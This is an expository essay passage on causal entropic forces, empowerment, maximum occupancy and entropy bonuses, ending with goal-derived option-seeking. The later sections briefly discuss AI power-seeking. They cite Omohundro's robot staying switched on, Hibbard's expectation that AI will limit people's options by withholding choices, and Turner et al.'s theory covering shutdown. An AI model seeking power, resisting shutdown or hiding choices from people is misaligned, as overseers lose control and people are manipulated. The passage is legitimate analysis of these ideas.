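Wissner-Gross and Freer's own formula gives the same result. The probability of a path depends on the sizes of its kicks but not on their directions. Each path that begins with a kick to the left therefore has an equally probable counterpart that begins with an equal kick to the right, and their contributions to the force cancel.

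A version with coin tosses makes this less surprising. Suppose the cart receives ten kicks, each equally likely to go left or right. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and each sends the cart and pole along a different path, whether the pole starts upright or hanging. The path entropy is therefore 10 bits in both cases. The paths spread further apart from the upright position, because small differences grow until the pole falls one way or the other, while from the hanging position they remain small wobbles. Path entropy depends on the number of paths and their probabilities, not on how far apart they are.

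A force did act on the particle in the maze because the number of ways forward varied from place to place, so the noise depended on the state. Gaussian noise can also vary with the state, and the force then points toward places with bigger random kicks, because doubling the variance adds half a bit of entropy per step. In a box that was hotter on one side, the force would push a particle toward that side, even if it had no more room there.

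Kappen looked for ways to rescue the force, and walls are the most obvious. In a corridor of five squares with a wall at each end, a particle moves one square left or right with equal probability. If the walls are elastic, a particle that heads into one bounces back to the square it came from. Every square then has four equally likely two-step paths, which gives an entropy of 2 bits, so there is no force. Now suppose that the walls are absorbing, so that hitting one ends the path, and that the program counts only the paths that survive. Two paths survive from an end square, three from the next square, and all four from the middle. If the surviving paths are equally likely, the entropies are 1, 1.58 and 2 bits, and the force points to the middle.

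As Kappen notes, Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the collisions in all their examples as elastic. They also write that paths leaving the allowed region have probability zero, which sounds like absorbing walls, and they use this statement to drop a term from their derivation. The term vanishes only if the total probability of all paths is the same from every starting point. With absorbing walls it isn't, because half the probability is lost from an end square and none from the middle. Rescaling the surviving probabilities would fix this, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls, and it is hard to see how that would explain why a pole swings up.

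Kappen also considers hidden variables, which are parts of the system that the calculation leaves out. With hidden variables, the next observed state no longer depends only on the present observed one, so the sum over separate steps no longer holds and the force need not be zero. He thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention leaving anything out, and they say that the diversity of paths covers the whole system.

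Having the program treat nearly identical paths as the same path would have a similar effect. Many of the hanging pole's 1,024 paths would merge while the upright pole's stayed distinct, producing a force in the right direction. But how close two paths must be to count as the same would be a third free parameter. Somebody would have to choose it, just as somebody had to decide whether the maze's four exits counted as one lawn.

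Making the time steps infinitely short doesn't help either, because path entropy then diverges. The usual remedy is relative entropy, which measures how much the probabilities of the paths differ from those under some reference motion. Relative entropy can depend on the starting state, so it could provide a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference motion. Kappen also shows that relative entropy equals the control effort needed to steer the system away from the reference motion, so it doesn't measure how many options the system has.

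Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Later simulations suggest how a program can nevertheless find a force where the formula gives none. Ebmeier (2017), in *Simulations of Pedestrian Flow and Lane Formation through Causal Entropy*, a bachelor's thesis from a Max Planck Institute in Göttingen, sets out the calculation. The program samples $M$ random paths and computes

$$F_j \approx \frac{2T_c}{T_r M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{ij}(0)\,\ln\frac{\Omega_i}{\langle\Omega\rangle}.$$

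In theory, $\Omega_i$ is inversely proportional to the probability of path $i$, but the program instead uses the path's spread, which is the average squared distance of its points from their mean position. Paths near an obstacle tend to fold back on themselves and spread less, so the force pushes away from obstacles. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza, 2017) uses the same measure.

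Measuring how far paths spread can give a different result from measuring their probabilities. In the corridor with elastic walls, the four paths from an end square are equally likely. But the two that begin with a step toward the wall cover one and two squares, while the two that begin with a step away cover two and three. A program that uses spread will therefore push the particle toward the middle, even though the path entropy is the same everywhere. Spread may well be the better measure of open options, but there is no thermodynamic principle that systems should maximize it. If the 2013 program worked in a similar way, its results could be genuine but not follow from the published formula.

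### Is it a law?

Wissner-Gross and Freer write that one can treat the causal entropic force as "a real microscopic force". Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* reported that they had "proposed the existence of a force". Wissner-Gross went further in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence".

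A real force of this kind should act on ordinary gases. Air molecules in a closed room have walls around them, random collisions and plenty of time. If the force pushed each molecule toward the centre, as it did the simulated particle, the air would be thinner near the walls, and a barometer would read lower there than in the middle of the room. Air doesn't behave this way. A defender could reply that $T_c$ is practically zero for air, but would then need a way to identify in advance which systems have a $T_c$ above zero. Picking them out by their adaptive behaviour would assume what the force is supposed to explain.

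The simulations avoid this difficulty because the programmer decides what the force acts on, which Wissner-Gross and Freer call "selectively applying" it. Gravity pulls on both a cart and its pole, but the entropic force acted only on the cart. In the tool puzzle, it acted only on the large disc, not on the two small ones. The programmer has to make this choice before the simulation starts, and it amounts to choosing which part is the agent.

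A physical force toward open futures would push an animal away from a concealed pit, whether or not the animal knew about it, because falling in would close off most of its futures. If the animal instead estimates the force from a learned model, as Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest, and the model doesn't include the pit, the animal will walk straight in. Pit traps work because animals do walk into pits they don't know about. An animal's behaviour therefore follows its model of the world, so the proposal describes an algorithm that an animal might run.

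Wissner-Gross and Freer give a Darwinian explanation for why animals would follow a causal entropic force. They describe agents as competing to consume future histories, much as replicators compete for material resources, and suggest that the ability to adapt to change helps an agent survive. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it implies that open futures are valuable because they help with survival, which is close to the goal-based explanation.

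The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the proposal in the New Yorker in 2013. They pointed out that apes prefer grapes to cucumbers and, when offered both, take the grapes instead of waiting to keep the choice open. People also get married, although marriage reduces their options. The preference for grapes is harder for the proposal to explain, because if eating either food leaves an ape with about the same range of futures, a force toward more futures gives it no reason to prefer one. A defender might say that grapes contain more sugar, and that more energy means more futures, but that explanation would have to work for every preference an animal has, including a taste for sweet things that contain no energy.

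Marriage is less clear-cut, because a couple can do things together that neither could do alone. Wissner-Gross's point that giving up options now can lead to more options later would also apply. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the time horizon and on which futures count as different, and the theory specifies neither.

Critics also thought that the simulations were hand-picked. In *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a forum discussion from 2013, one commenter argued that any program that maximizes something will solve some problems. The commenter suggested that the tool-use result could be produced by running the simulation, seeing where the discs end up, and only then labelling them as a hand, a tool and a piece of food. This is a little unfair, since Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled their puzzles on existing tests for animals. But the labels matter. If the disc in the tube stood for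 a wasp instead of food, the large disc would release it in the same way, whereas a chimpanzee would probably leave the wasp there.

Ball thought the criticism applied mainly to the publicity, and he found the journal article itself modest. A promotional video for Entropica claimed the software could earn money by trading stocks without being told to. Ball asked whether it had really made money or had just done reasonably well in a simple simulated market. Davis told him that the disagreement partly reflected their disciplines. A physicist may be impressed when one short equation produces something like elementary intelligence, but psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care much less about simplicity.

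The best defence of the proposal is to treat it as a simplified model rather than a law. Ball compares it to simple mechanical models that produce something like walking on two legs, which can teach us about walking without including everything a leg does. Similarly, "animals act as if they were keeping many futures open" could be a useful approximation even if no force pushes on them. Kappen's objection would then be a reason to choose a better measure than path entropy, and the ape's taste for grapes would be a detail the model omits. But to be worth using, the model has to predict behaviour better than its rivals, or equally well with fewer assumptions. Most of the later work has tried to do this for groups.

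### Flocks, crowds and chains

Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use the causal entropic idea without a physical force. They call it "an assertion about our knowledge" of what a system will do. If we know nothing about which future path an agent will take, we should treat all possible paths as equally likely, and from that we can infer something about its next move.

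Their first example has eight agents and two doors. Behind one door are four further options, behind the other only one, and either door could be the better one. If all five final options are equally likely, each agent goes through the better door with probability 4/5. Averaged over the two possible arrangements, the probability that $A$ of the $N$ agents choose door A is

$$P(A) = \frac12\binom{N}{A}\frac{4^{A}+4^{N-A}}{5^{N}}.$$

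For eight agents, this gives a 17% chance that all choose the same door, compared with under 1% if each tossed a coin. Mann and Garnett conclude that maximizing path entropy makes groups stick together.

The same prediction follows from assuming that agents have goals. Suppose each agent wants one of the five final options and knows where it is, but we don't know which. We should then expect it to choose the better door with probability 4/5, and the formula for the group is identical. We therefore can't use the prediction to determine whether the agents are seeking open futures or pursuing goals we can't see.

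Mann and Garnett say that their agents don't know which door is better. In that case they would split up like coin tosses unless they copied one another. The model does imply a rule for copying. When an agent sees that $A$ others have chosen one door and $B$ the other, and neither branch of the future can run into a dead end, it picks the first door with probability

$$\frac{A+1}{A+B+2}.$$

After three agents have chosen the first door and one the second, for example, the next chooses the first with probability 2/3. This resembles Weber's law, a rule from psychology that responses depend on proportions, and Mann and Garnett treat the match as support for the model. They say early on that these social rules emerge without any consideration of whether they are adaptive. But they later say that the agents aren't actively maximizing entropy and that evolution has produced social rules that tend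 to do so, which makes adaptation the cause.

In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023), each simulated animal can keep going, speed up, slow down, or turn 15 degrees left or right at each step. It looks six steps ahead, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible sequences of moves. For each sequence, it calculates what it would see if the other animals carried on in a straight line. It sees through a ring of simple light sensors, which are dark where another animal blocks the view. It then makes the move that leads to the most varied collection of future views.

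With fast movement and moderate turning, the agents formed dense flocks that flew in the same direction, as some birds do. Other settings produced disordered or rotating groups that looked more like insects or fish. Many other flocking models include rules that make agents align or stay close, but this one had no such rules. In the flocks, other agents blocked about half of each agent's view, which agrees with observations of some real flocks.

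Kappen's objection doesn't apply here, because Turner measures the entropy of views, and many different paths can lead to the same view. But cohesive groups formed mainly when agents had between about 10 and 100 sensors and looked at least three steps ahead. With too few sensors, most views are identical, and with too many, nearly all of them are different, so the agents can't usefully compare moves.

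Turner also found that flocks became slightly more orderly when agents allowed for some random turning by their neighbours. Order was highest when the assumed turning was about 5 to 7 degrees per step, close to how much the neighbours really varied. He suggests that the agents were then predicting one another more accurately. One would expect this if a predictive procedure rather than a physical force produces the flock. Turner's reason for the procedure is that animals with access to varied futures can more easily find food or escape predators when they need to, so he treats open options as a means to those ends.

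Hornischer and colleagues studied how the effects of the spread-based force change as agents look further ahead. They simulated 800 discs that pushed away from one another's possible paths. When the imagined paths reached less than one disc's width, the discs stayed scattered. At about three widths they formed short chains, at about six a labyrinth, and at about ten a pattern of cells. The change began when the paths became long enough to reach neighbouring discs. Hornischer and colleagues present this as a universal mechanism in the collective behaviour of organisms that process information. However, they defined cognitive competence as the ability to maximize possible moves, and all their agents followed that rule. The simulation shows what such agents would do, but gives no evidence that real organisms follow the rule.

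Ebmeier's thesis is useful because it compares simulations with and without the force. He simulated pedestrians walking in opposite directions along a channel, each with a preferred speed and direction. Real pedestrians form lanes in this situation, and the simulated ones did so whether the force was on or off. With it off, they scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separated lanes. The force mostly added small instabilities. At one of the strongest settings, it reduced the average number of lanes from about 12 to 9, and when the pedestrians walked slowly, it could destroy the lanes. Ebmeier concludes that the force acts as "intelligent noise" and may help to model crowds. His comparison gives little reason to think the force causes lanes, which form because people want to go in different directions and get in each other's way.

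Chains don't require foresight either. Andrecut (2025), in *Entropically Driven Agents*, put simple agents on a grid, where each moved at random into an empty neighbouring square and stopped while it was touching at least two others. The agents had no model of the future, but they still gathered into long, branching chains. These connected one side of the grid to the other once agents filled about 46% of the squares, compared with about 59% for agents placed at random and left there. Andrecut attributes the clustering to an attractive entropic force that emerges from the agents' local arrangement. The stopping rule alone may explain it, because it holds agents in place once they meet. Either way, chain formation is not evidence that agents are maximizing path entropy.

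Even agents that keep their options open can form very different groups, depending on how one measures options. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) compares two models. In the earlier one, by Charlesworth and Turner, agents maximize the number of different views they can reach. In the other, agents maximize empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what they later observe. Charlesworth and Turner's agents lined up and stayed together, while the empowerment agents split into bands heading in opposite directions. The empowerment agents also moved continuously instead of choosing from a few fixed moves, so the choice of measure may not account for the whole difference.

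## Agents built to keep their options open

A designer who writes option-seeking into a program has to define exactly what counts as an option, and researchers have proposed two main measures. Empowerment measures how much an agent can control what it later observes, while path occupancy measures how varied its future actions and states will be. The two often favour the same states, but in some simple cases they lead to opposite choices.

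### Empowerment

Engineers usually write a new utility function for each task they give a machine. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one that would work everywhere. They noticed that animals and people in very different circumstances seek control. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and a good Othello player tries to have many legal moves. So they proposed that an agent with nothing more specific to do should keep its options open.

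To measure options, they borrowed an idea from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information it can carry from one end to the other. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a line of this kind, in which the agent sends by acting and receives by sensing. If $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ is the sensor reading that follows, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S), \qquad I(A^n;S) = H(S) - H(S\,|\,A^n).$$

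The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information the reading provides about the actions. $H(S)$ is large when many readings are possible. $H(S|A^n)$ is the uncertainty about the reading once the actions are known, so it is small when the actions reliably determine the reading. An agent therefore has high empowerment only if it can bring about many readings and choose which one it gets. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

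The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the best of these only serves to score a state and doesn't predict what the agent will do there. An agent that maximizes empowerment typically scores each state it could reach next and moves to the highest-scoring one.

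Even this definition has more than one version. In the original, open-loop version, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop version, it can observe its surroundings between actions. Suppose one button turns a lamp red and another turns it green, but a coin toss decides which button does which. An agent that must commit to a button before the toss has no control over the colour and scores 0 bits. If it can see the result of the toss before it presses, it scores 1 bit.

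Empowerment depends just as much on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid, where at each step it could stay or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. It can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. An immovable box blocks some routes and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if the agent can't sense where the pushable box is, the figure goes back to 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent can still push the box, but an empowerment maximizer no longer has a reason to go near it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix to specify explicitly which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

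The designer also has to choose the horizon. In a maze of 100 squares, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, and that squares with high empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that with a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a small room can score the same as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same and it has no reason to move. The same happens if the agent can sense every action it has taken, since each sequence then counts as a different outcome. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know and can do everything see no difference between one situation and another.

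The best-known demonstration uses the cart and pole again. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) let an agent push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Its sensor measured only the angle of the pole, sorted into 101 bins. For each state, the program worked out the effects of all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes and used them to calculate the state's empowerment. The agent then chose whichever push led to the state with higher empowerment. It balanced the pole, although balancing was not programmed as a goal.

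Empowerment avoids Kappen's objection to path entropy because it counts outcomes that the agent can tell apart. When the pole is nearly upright, different sequences of pushes send it to different angles. Once it has leaned too far, every sequence ends with it lying on the cart, and empowerment is zero. This difference depends on the sensor's bins, which Klyubin and colleagues had to choose. If the sensor had reported only the cart's position, which the agent can still change after the pole has fallen, the agent would have had little reason to balance the pole.

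A pole that leaned to one side but was already swinging back scored up to 0.07 bits more than an upright one. The agent couldn't reach those states by its own pushes and stay in them, so it balanced the pole upright instead. Its behaviour therefore depended on what the cart could do as well as on the objective.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) explains more generally why empowerment leads agents to such precarious positions. When an agent can make only weak pushes, its empowerment depends on how strongly the system amplifies them, and an upright pole turns a small push into a large movement. The paper also shows that a variant of the causal entropic force, in which the agent acts only at the start of each path, is a special case of a generalized empowerment. But it stresses that empowerment counts only the variety an agent can generate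 on purpose, whereas the 2013 force also counted variety that comes from passive diffusion.

### Path occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to move through as many different actions and states as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep moving. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows a path $\tau$ of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ receives the return

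$$R(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots, \qquad r_t = \alpha\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a_t|s_t)} + \beta\ln\frac{1}{p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

Here $r_t$ is what the agent earns at step $t$, $\pi$ is the probability with which its policy picks the action, and $p$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state. An improbable step earns more than a probable one. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less and so plays the part of a horizon. On average, the return from a state $s$ is

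$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad h_t = \alpha H(A|s_t) + \beta H(S'|s_t,a_t).$$

The weight $\alpha$ rewards the agent for varying its actions, and $\beta$ rewards it for unpredictable results. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that adds up over successive steps, varies smoothly with probability, and gives more credit for rarer paths. The proof doesn't determine $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$, or which actions and states the model should include.

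In an open space without dangers, maximizing occupancy means wandering at random. In one simulation, though, the agent could die. It moved through four rooms with a small food source in each, used a unit of energy with every step, and could no longer move once it ran out. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved early. The agent maximizing occupancy filled its reserves and then toured all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation, even though it got no direct reward for eating.

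In another simulation, a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then run for the food. The occupancy mouse led the cat clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive, with enough random moves added to give it the same average lifespan, went clockwise about 90% of the time. On the cart, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side within the permitted angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing, whereas an empowerment agent kept it close to upright. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard learning algorithm and no reward except action entropy. It learned to walk, and sometimes jumped and spun. After they added an energy supply and a source of food, it walked straight to the food before wandering off again.

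In most of these runs, $\beta$ was zero, so the agents sought variety only in their own actions. In one test of a higher $\beta$, an agent could open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and almost always with $\beta=1$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent's objective counts the pet's movements as unpredictable changes of state, so the agent would open the fence just as readily for a randomly moving object, such as a plastic bag in the wind.

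Whether the agents avoid death depends on how the programmer represents it. In these models, a dead agent's only action is to stay where it is, so death brings no more entropy of any kind. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that a real body that decays and disperses can end up in far more arrangements than a living one, so an agent that wanted only varied states should find death attractive. The objection doesn't apply when $\beta=0$, because a corpse performs no actions, however many states it passes through. But then the program must specify what counts as an action and whose actions count. Kiefer argues that the agent stays alive because of this division between itself and its surroundings. Empowerment handles death more naturally, since a dead animal has no control over anything.

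### Variety and control at a fork

A small example shows how the measures differ. An agent at a fork can go left to a permanent state A, where nothing further happens, or right to a junction J. At J it has three actions, each leading to a different permanent state. In a noisy version of the junction, J′, the agent still has three actions, but chance picks which of the three permanent states it reaches, whatever it does.

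| Measure | A | J | J′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy under random action | 0 | $\ln 3$ | $\ln 3$ |
| Empowerment | 0 | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits | 0 |
| Occupancy value | 0 | $\alpha\ln 3$ | $(\alpha+\beta)\ln 3$ |

Path entropy, calculated here only from the places visited, is the same at J and J′ because each leads to three equally likely futures. Empowerment is zero at J′ because the outcome reveals nothing about the action. The occupancy value of J′ is the sum of $\alpha \ln 3$ for the variety of the agent's actions and $\beta \ln 3$ for the unpredictability of the outcome. An empowerment agent therefore chooses J over J′, while an occupancy agent favours J′ if $\beta$ is positive and has no preference if $\beta=0$. A negative $\beta$ lowers the value of states with unpredictable outcomes. At $\beta=-\alpha$, the value of J′ falls to zero, and the occupancy agent ranks the three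 states in the same order as an empowerment agent.

The agents also choose differently at the fork. An empowerment agent always goes right if J is there. An occupancy agent with $\beta=0$ goes right with probability $3^\gamma/(1+3^\gamma)$, which is about 73% when $\gamma=0.9$. It doesn't always go right because that would make its behaviour less varied. If J′ replaces J and $\alpha=\beta$, that probability rises to about 88%, but the empowerment agent no longer has a reason to prefer going right.

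Having more possible futures is therefore different from having more control over them, and anyone proposing a law of option-seeking has to specify which one nature maximizes. Wissner-Gross's talk of controlling all possible futures sounds like empowerment, but the formula that he and Freer published doesn't distinguish outcomes an agent can choose from outcomes that vary regardless of what it does.

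Neither empowerment nor occupancy is the same as knowledge. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. When the machine starts, an agent must choose between two permanent modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The other keeps the display responding to the agent's buttons but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. If empowerment is the reward, every optimal policy keeps the display, because the agent can always change what it shows. In a separate example, the best occupancy policies read an unknown fact about the environment only a third of the time. Someone who learned that the alarm would ring could plan to leave the building, but these objectives don't reward that unless the model includes the building and a way out.

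### Comparisons with active inference

Active inference is another theory of how agents could act without an external reward. The agent has built-in expectations about the states it should be in, such as being well fed, and chooses actions that it expects to fulfil them. It does this by minimizing a quantity called expected free energy. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) writes this quantity as

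$$\mathcal{G} = \langle \ell,\mu\rangle - \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\rho_t),$$

where $\mu$ is how often the agent expects to take each action in each state, $\ell$ is the cost of doing so, and $\rho_t$ is the probability distribution over states at time $t$. To make $\mathcal{G}$ small, the agent has to avoid costly states and otherwise spread itself over many. It therefore has a taste for variety too, but with explicit limits. Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and occupancy are all ways of maximizing entropy under constraints, and that they differ mainly in where the constraints come from.

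Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argued that active inference agents settle into one fixed way of behaving. Kiefer replied that a fuller version of the theory also favours varied policies, and that the agents in the experiments could see everything, so the part of the theory that deals with uncertainty had no effect.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) removed the second of these limitations. Its agents lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went, and an agent had to visit a source to find out whether it was full. The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources, while the active inference agent usually stayed near one. The active inference agent has an adjustable level of randomness in how it picks actions. It lived longest when this was low but covered little ground, and as the randomness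 increased it explored more and died sooner. At the setting where the two agents' policies were about equally random and their lifespans were similar, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and the active inference agent made 3.8.

This result doesn't fully answer Kiefer. The program adds randomness when the agent picks an action but, unlike his fuller version, doesn't reward the agent for having choices later. The test also doesn't show that occupancy is the better theory of animals, many of which stay close to a reliable source of food. Both agents became more variable when well fed and more direct when hungry, so we couldn't use that pattern in an animal to determine which objective it follows, if either.

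The empowerment agent in the same experiment found one food source and stayed near it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave it a horizon of five steps because a longer one would have needed far more computation. The two sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one couldn't take the other into account. It stayed put more because of the short horizon than because of a general preference for staying in one place.

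### Entropy bonuses in training

Entropy also appears in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The idea came partly from the reverse problem of working out someone's goals by watching what they do. Many goals and habits could explain why a driver usually takes the motorway. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues chose the most random distribution over sequences of decisions that still matched the observed behaviour. This is Jaynes's method, which Dewar applied to heat flows. When each action has only one possible result, a sequence's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its total reward. A route with one unit less reward is then about 37% as likely as the better one. The entropy here reflects the observer's caution about assuming too much, not a wish among drivers to keep their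 options open.

Later algorithms use entropy to train agents. They add a bonus to the reward, so that the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t + \alpha H(A|s_t)\big)\right].$$

The bonus encourages the agent to keep trying different actions during learning. If the bonus is small, the reward still determines most of the agent's behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere and future entropy is discounted, the objective reduces to the occupancy objective with $\beta=0$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot this way.

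A large bonus can make an agent seek options even when doing so reduces its reward. Suppose an agent at the fork gets a reward of 1 for reaching A and nothing for any of the states beyond J. Without a bonus, it should always go left. With a bonus, it goes right with probability $3/(3+e^{1/\alpha})$, which is 52% when $\alpha=1$ and about 1 in 7,000 when $\alpha=0.1$.

The form of the bonus matters too. Many developers, including those who fine-tune language models, use relative entropy, which penalizes an agent for departing from a reference policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that this penalty removes the attraction of having many actions. If the reference policy picks at random, the agent gets no more credit for choosing freely among three actions than for taking the only one available. At the fork, with $\alpha=1$, the probability of going right drops from 52% to 27%. So an agent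 trained with an entropy term won't necessarily seek options.

This entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are, not heat. A chess program that picks at random among eight moves has a policy entropy of 3 bits, and one that always plays the same move has 0 bits, but the computers that run them may give off the same heat. The equations resemble those of physics, and engineers even call $\alpha$ a temperature, although it isn't a physical one. The equations are similar because both describe the most spread-out probability distribution under a constraint.

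### Does their success support the physical explanation?

These agents are the physical explanation's most impressive examples. The same definition of empowerment could be used to balance a pole and to identify the central squares of a maze. The occupancy agents came closer to what Wissner-Gross had in mind, because they developed what look like goals. The mouse learned to reach its food and the robot learned to walk without being rewarded for either, because doing so made further movement possible. So an agent can behave competently without a reward for each task, and purposes such as eating can arise from a general preference for keeping options open.

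But this happened because someone had chosen the objective. A programmer could reverse the objective's sign and produce an agent that minimizes its empowerment, by letting the pole fall or walking into the most confined corner of the maze. That agent would run on the same computer under the same laws of physics, so the original agent's success can't show that physics favours keeping options open.

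The designer also chose the horizon and the variables, and each choice changed the behaviour. A simulation by Klyubin and colleagues gives only limited support to the idea that nature could make these choices instead. They let simulated evolution design an agent's sensors, which detected a signal spreading from a central source, but they chose what evolution should favour. The simulation kept the sensors that gave the agent the most empowerment, minus a small penalty for each point they sampled. Nobody specified the shapes that evolved. Up to 11 squares from the source, the best sensors formed a cluster that roughly located it, and from 12 squares outward they formed an arc that gave only its direction.

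The cart example shows especially clearly how behaviour depends on the chosen objective. An empowerment agent holds the pole near upright, while an occupancy agent swings it about. At most one of these objectives could be a law of nature, and simulations can't be used to decide between them, because each agent does what its own objective requires. The evidence would have to come from animals, which nobody programmed, and it would have to rule out ordinary rewards combined with some randomness.

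The occupancy agents also fit the goal-based explanation. Their final goal is to keep moving in varied ways, and they seek food and avoid death as means to it, just as Omohundro's robot stays switched on to play chess. Unusually, their final goal is itself a kind of option-seeking. They show that such a goal is possible, as we would expect from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

Salge and colleagues suggested that if someone could prove the principle of maximum entropy production, Wissner-Gross and Freer's work might provide a simple, physics-based forerunner of empowerment, but they judged the attempts so far unsuccessful. Their own argument for empowerment is that being prepared tends to be useful, which is why most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They hypothesize that evolution gave animals a general liking for being prepared because it couldn't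 equip them separately for every problem they might meet. They also note that a machine that maximizes empowerment won't go to the state someone wants it to reach if that state offers few options.

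## Deriving option-seeking from goals

An agent that doesn't value options for their own sake may still keep them open because they help it get something else. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) agreed that Wissner-Gross and Freer's balancing pole leaves more choices for later when it is upright, but he treated those choices as a means to an end. An AI system with more available actions can usually get more utility, so a system that maximizes utility will try to have more of them.

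Hibbard's example was a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello. It scored each board position by adding up several features, and learned how much weight to give each one. A feature that didn't help it win would end up with a weight of zero. He then added a measure of mobility, the number of legal moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. The program learned to seek mobility and improved so much that nobody in his university department could beat it. Its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

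Klyubin and colleagues had also used Othello to argue for empowerment. But Hibbard's program had the goal of winning, and mobility was given weight because it helped achieve that goal. On the last move of a game, mobility is worth nothing, and a player who wants to win should take the move that leaves it with the most discs. The value of mobility also varies between games. It is the main feature in Othello programs, according to *Research Re* (2024), while chess programs typically combine it with others, such as material and king safety.

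Hibbard's measure also subtracts the opponent's moves. A player that wants to win has a reason to limit those moves, but a causal entropic force would not provide one, because path entropy counts every way the game could go, including the ways the opponent chooses. Hibbard expects advanced AI systems to limit the options of competing agents too, for instance by not telling people about choices the system doesn't want them to make.

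Othello has only one goal, though, and the general claim is about nearly all goals. A chess experiment comes closer to testing that claim. Beal and Smith (1994) had a program score positions with random numbers. When it looked one move ahead, it played at random, as expected, but its play rapidly became stronger as it looked further ahead.

Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, analysed this result mathematically. Suppose the opponent has $n$ possible replies, each with a random score between 0 and 1. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the lowest-scoring reply, whose score averages $1/(n+1)$. This average is 1/2 for one reply and 1/10 for nine, so the program favours moves that leave the opponent few replies. On its own turn, the program can pick the highest of $n$ scores, which averages $n/(n+1)$, so it favours positions where it will have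 many moves. The preference for mobility came from looking ahead with arbitrary scores, without anyone programming it in, and it improved the program's play because mobility happens to help in chess.

### Options as lists of visits

Hibbard did not prove that options help with most goals, and he admitted that his mathematical framework could not analyse some instrumental actions, partly because it assumed that the agent could not die. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Alexander Turner (not the author of the flocking model), Smith and colleagues developed a theory that covers death and shutdown.

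The theory starts with a Markov decision process that has no reward function yet. One example is the fork from the comparison of measures. Its permanent states are A, on the left, and B, C and D, beyond the junction J or its noisy version J′.

For each policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$, Turner and colleagues list how often the agent will visit every state, counting later visits for less. They call this list a visit distribution:

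$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}].$$

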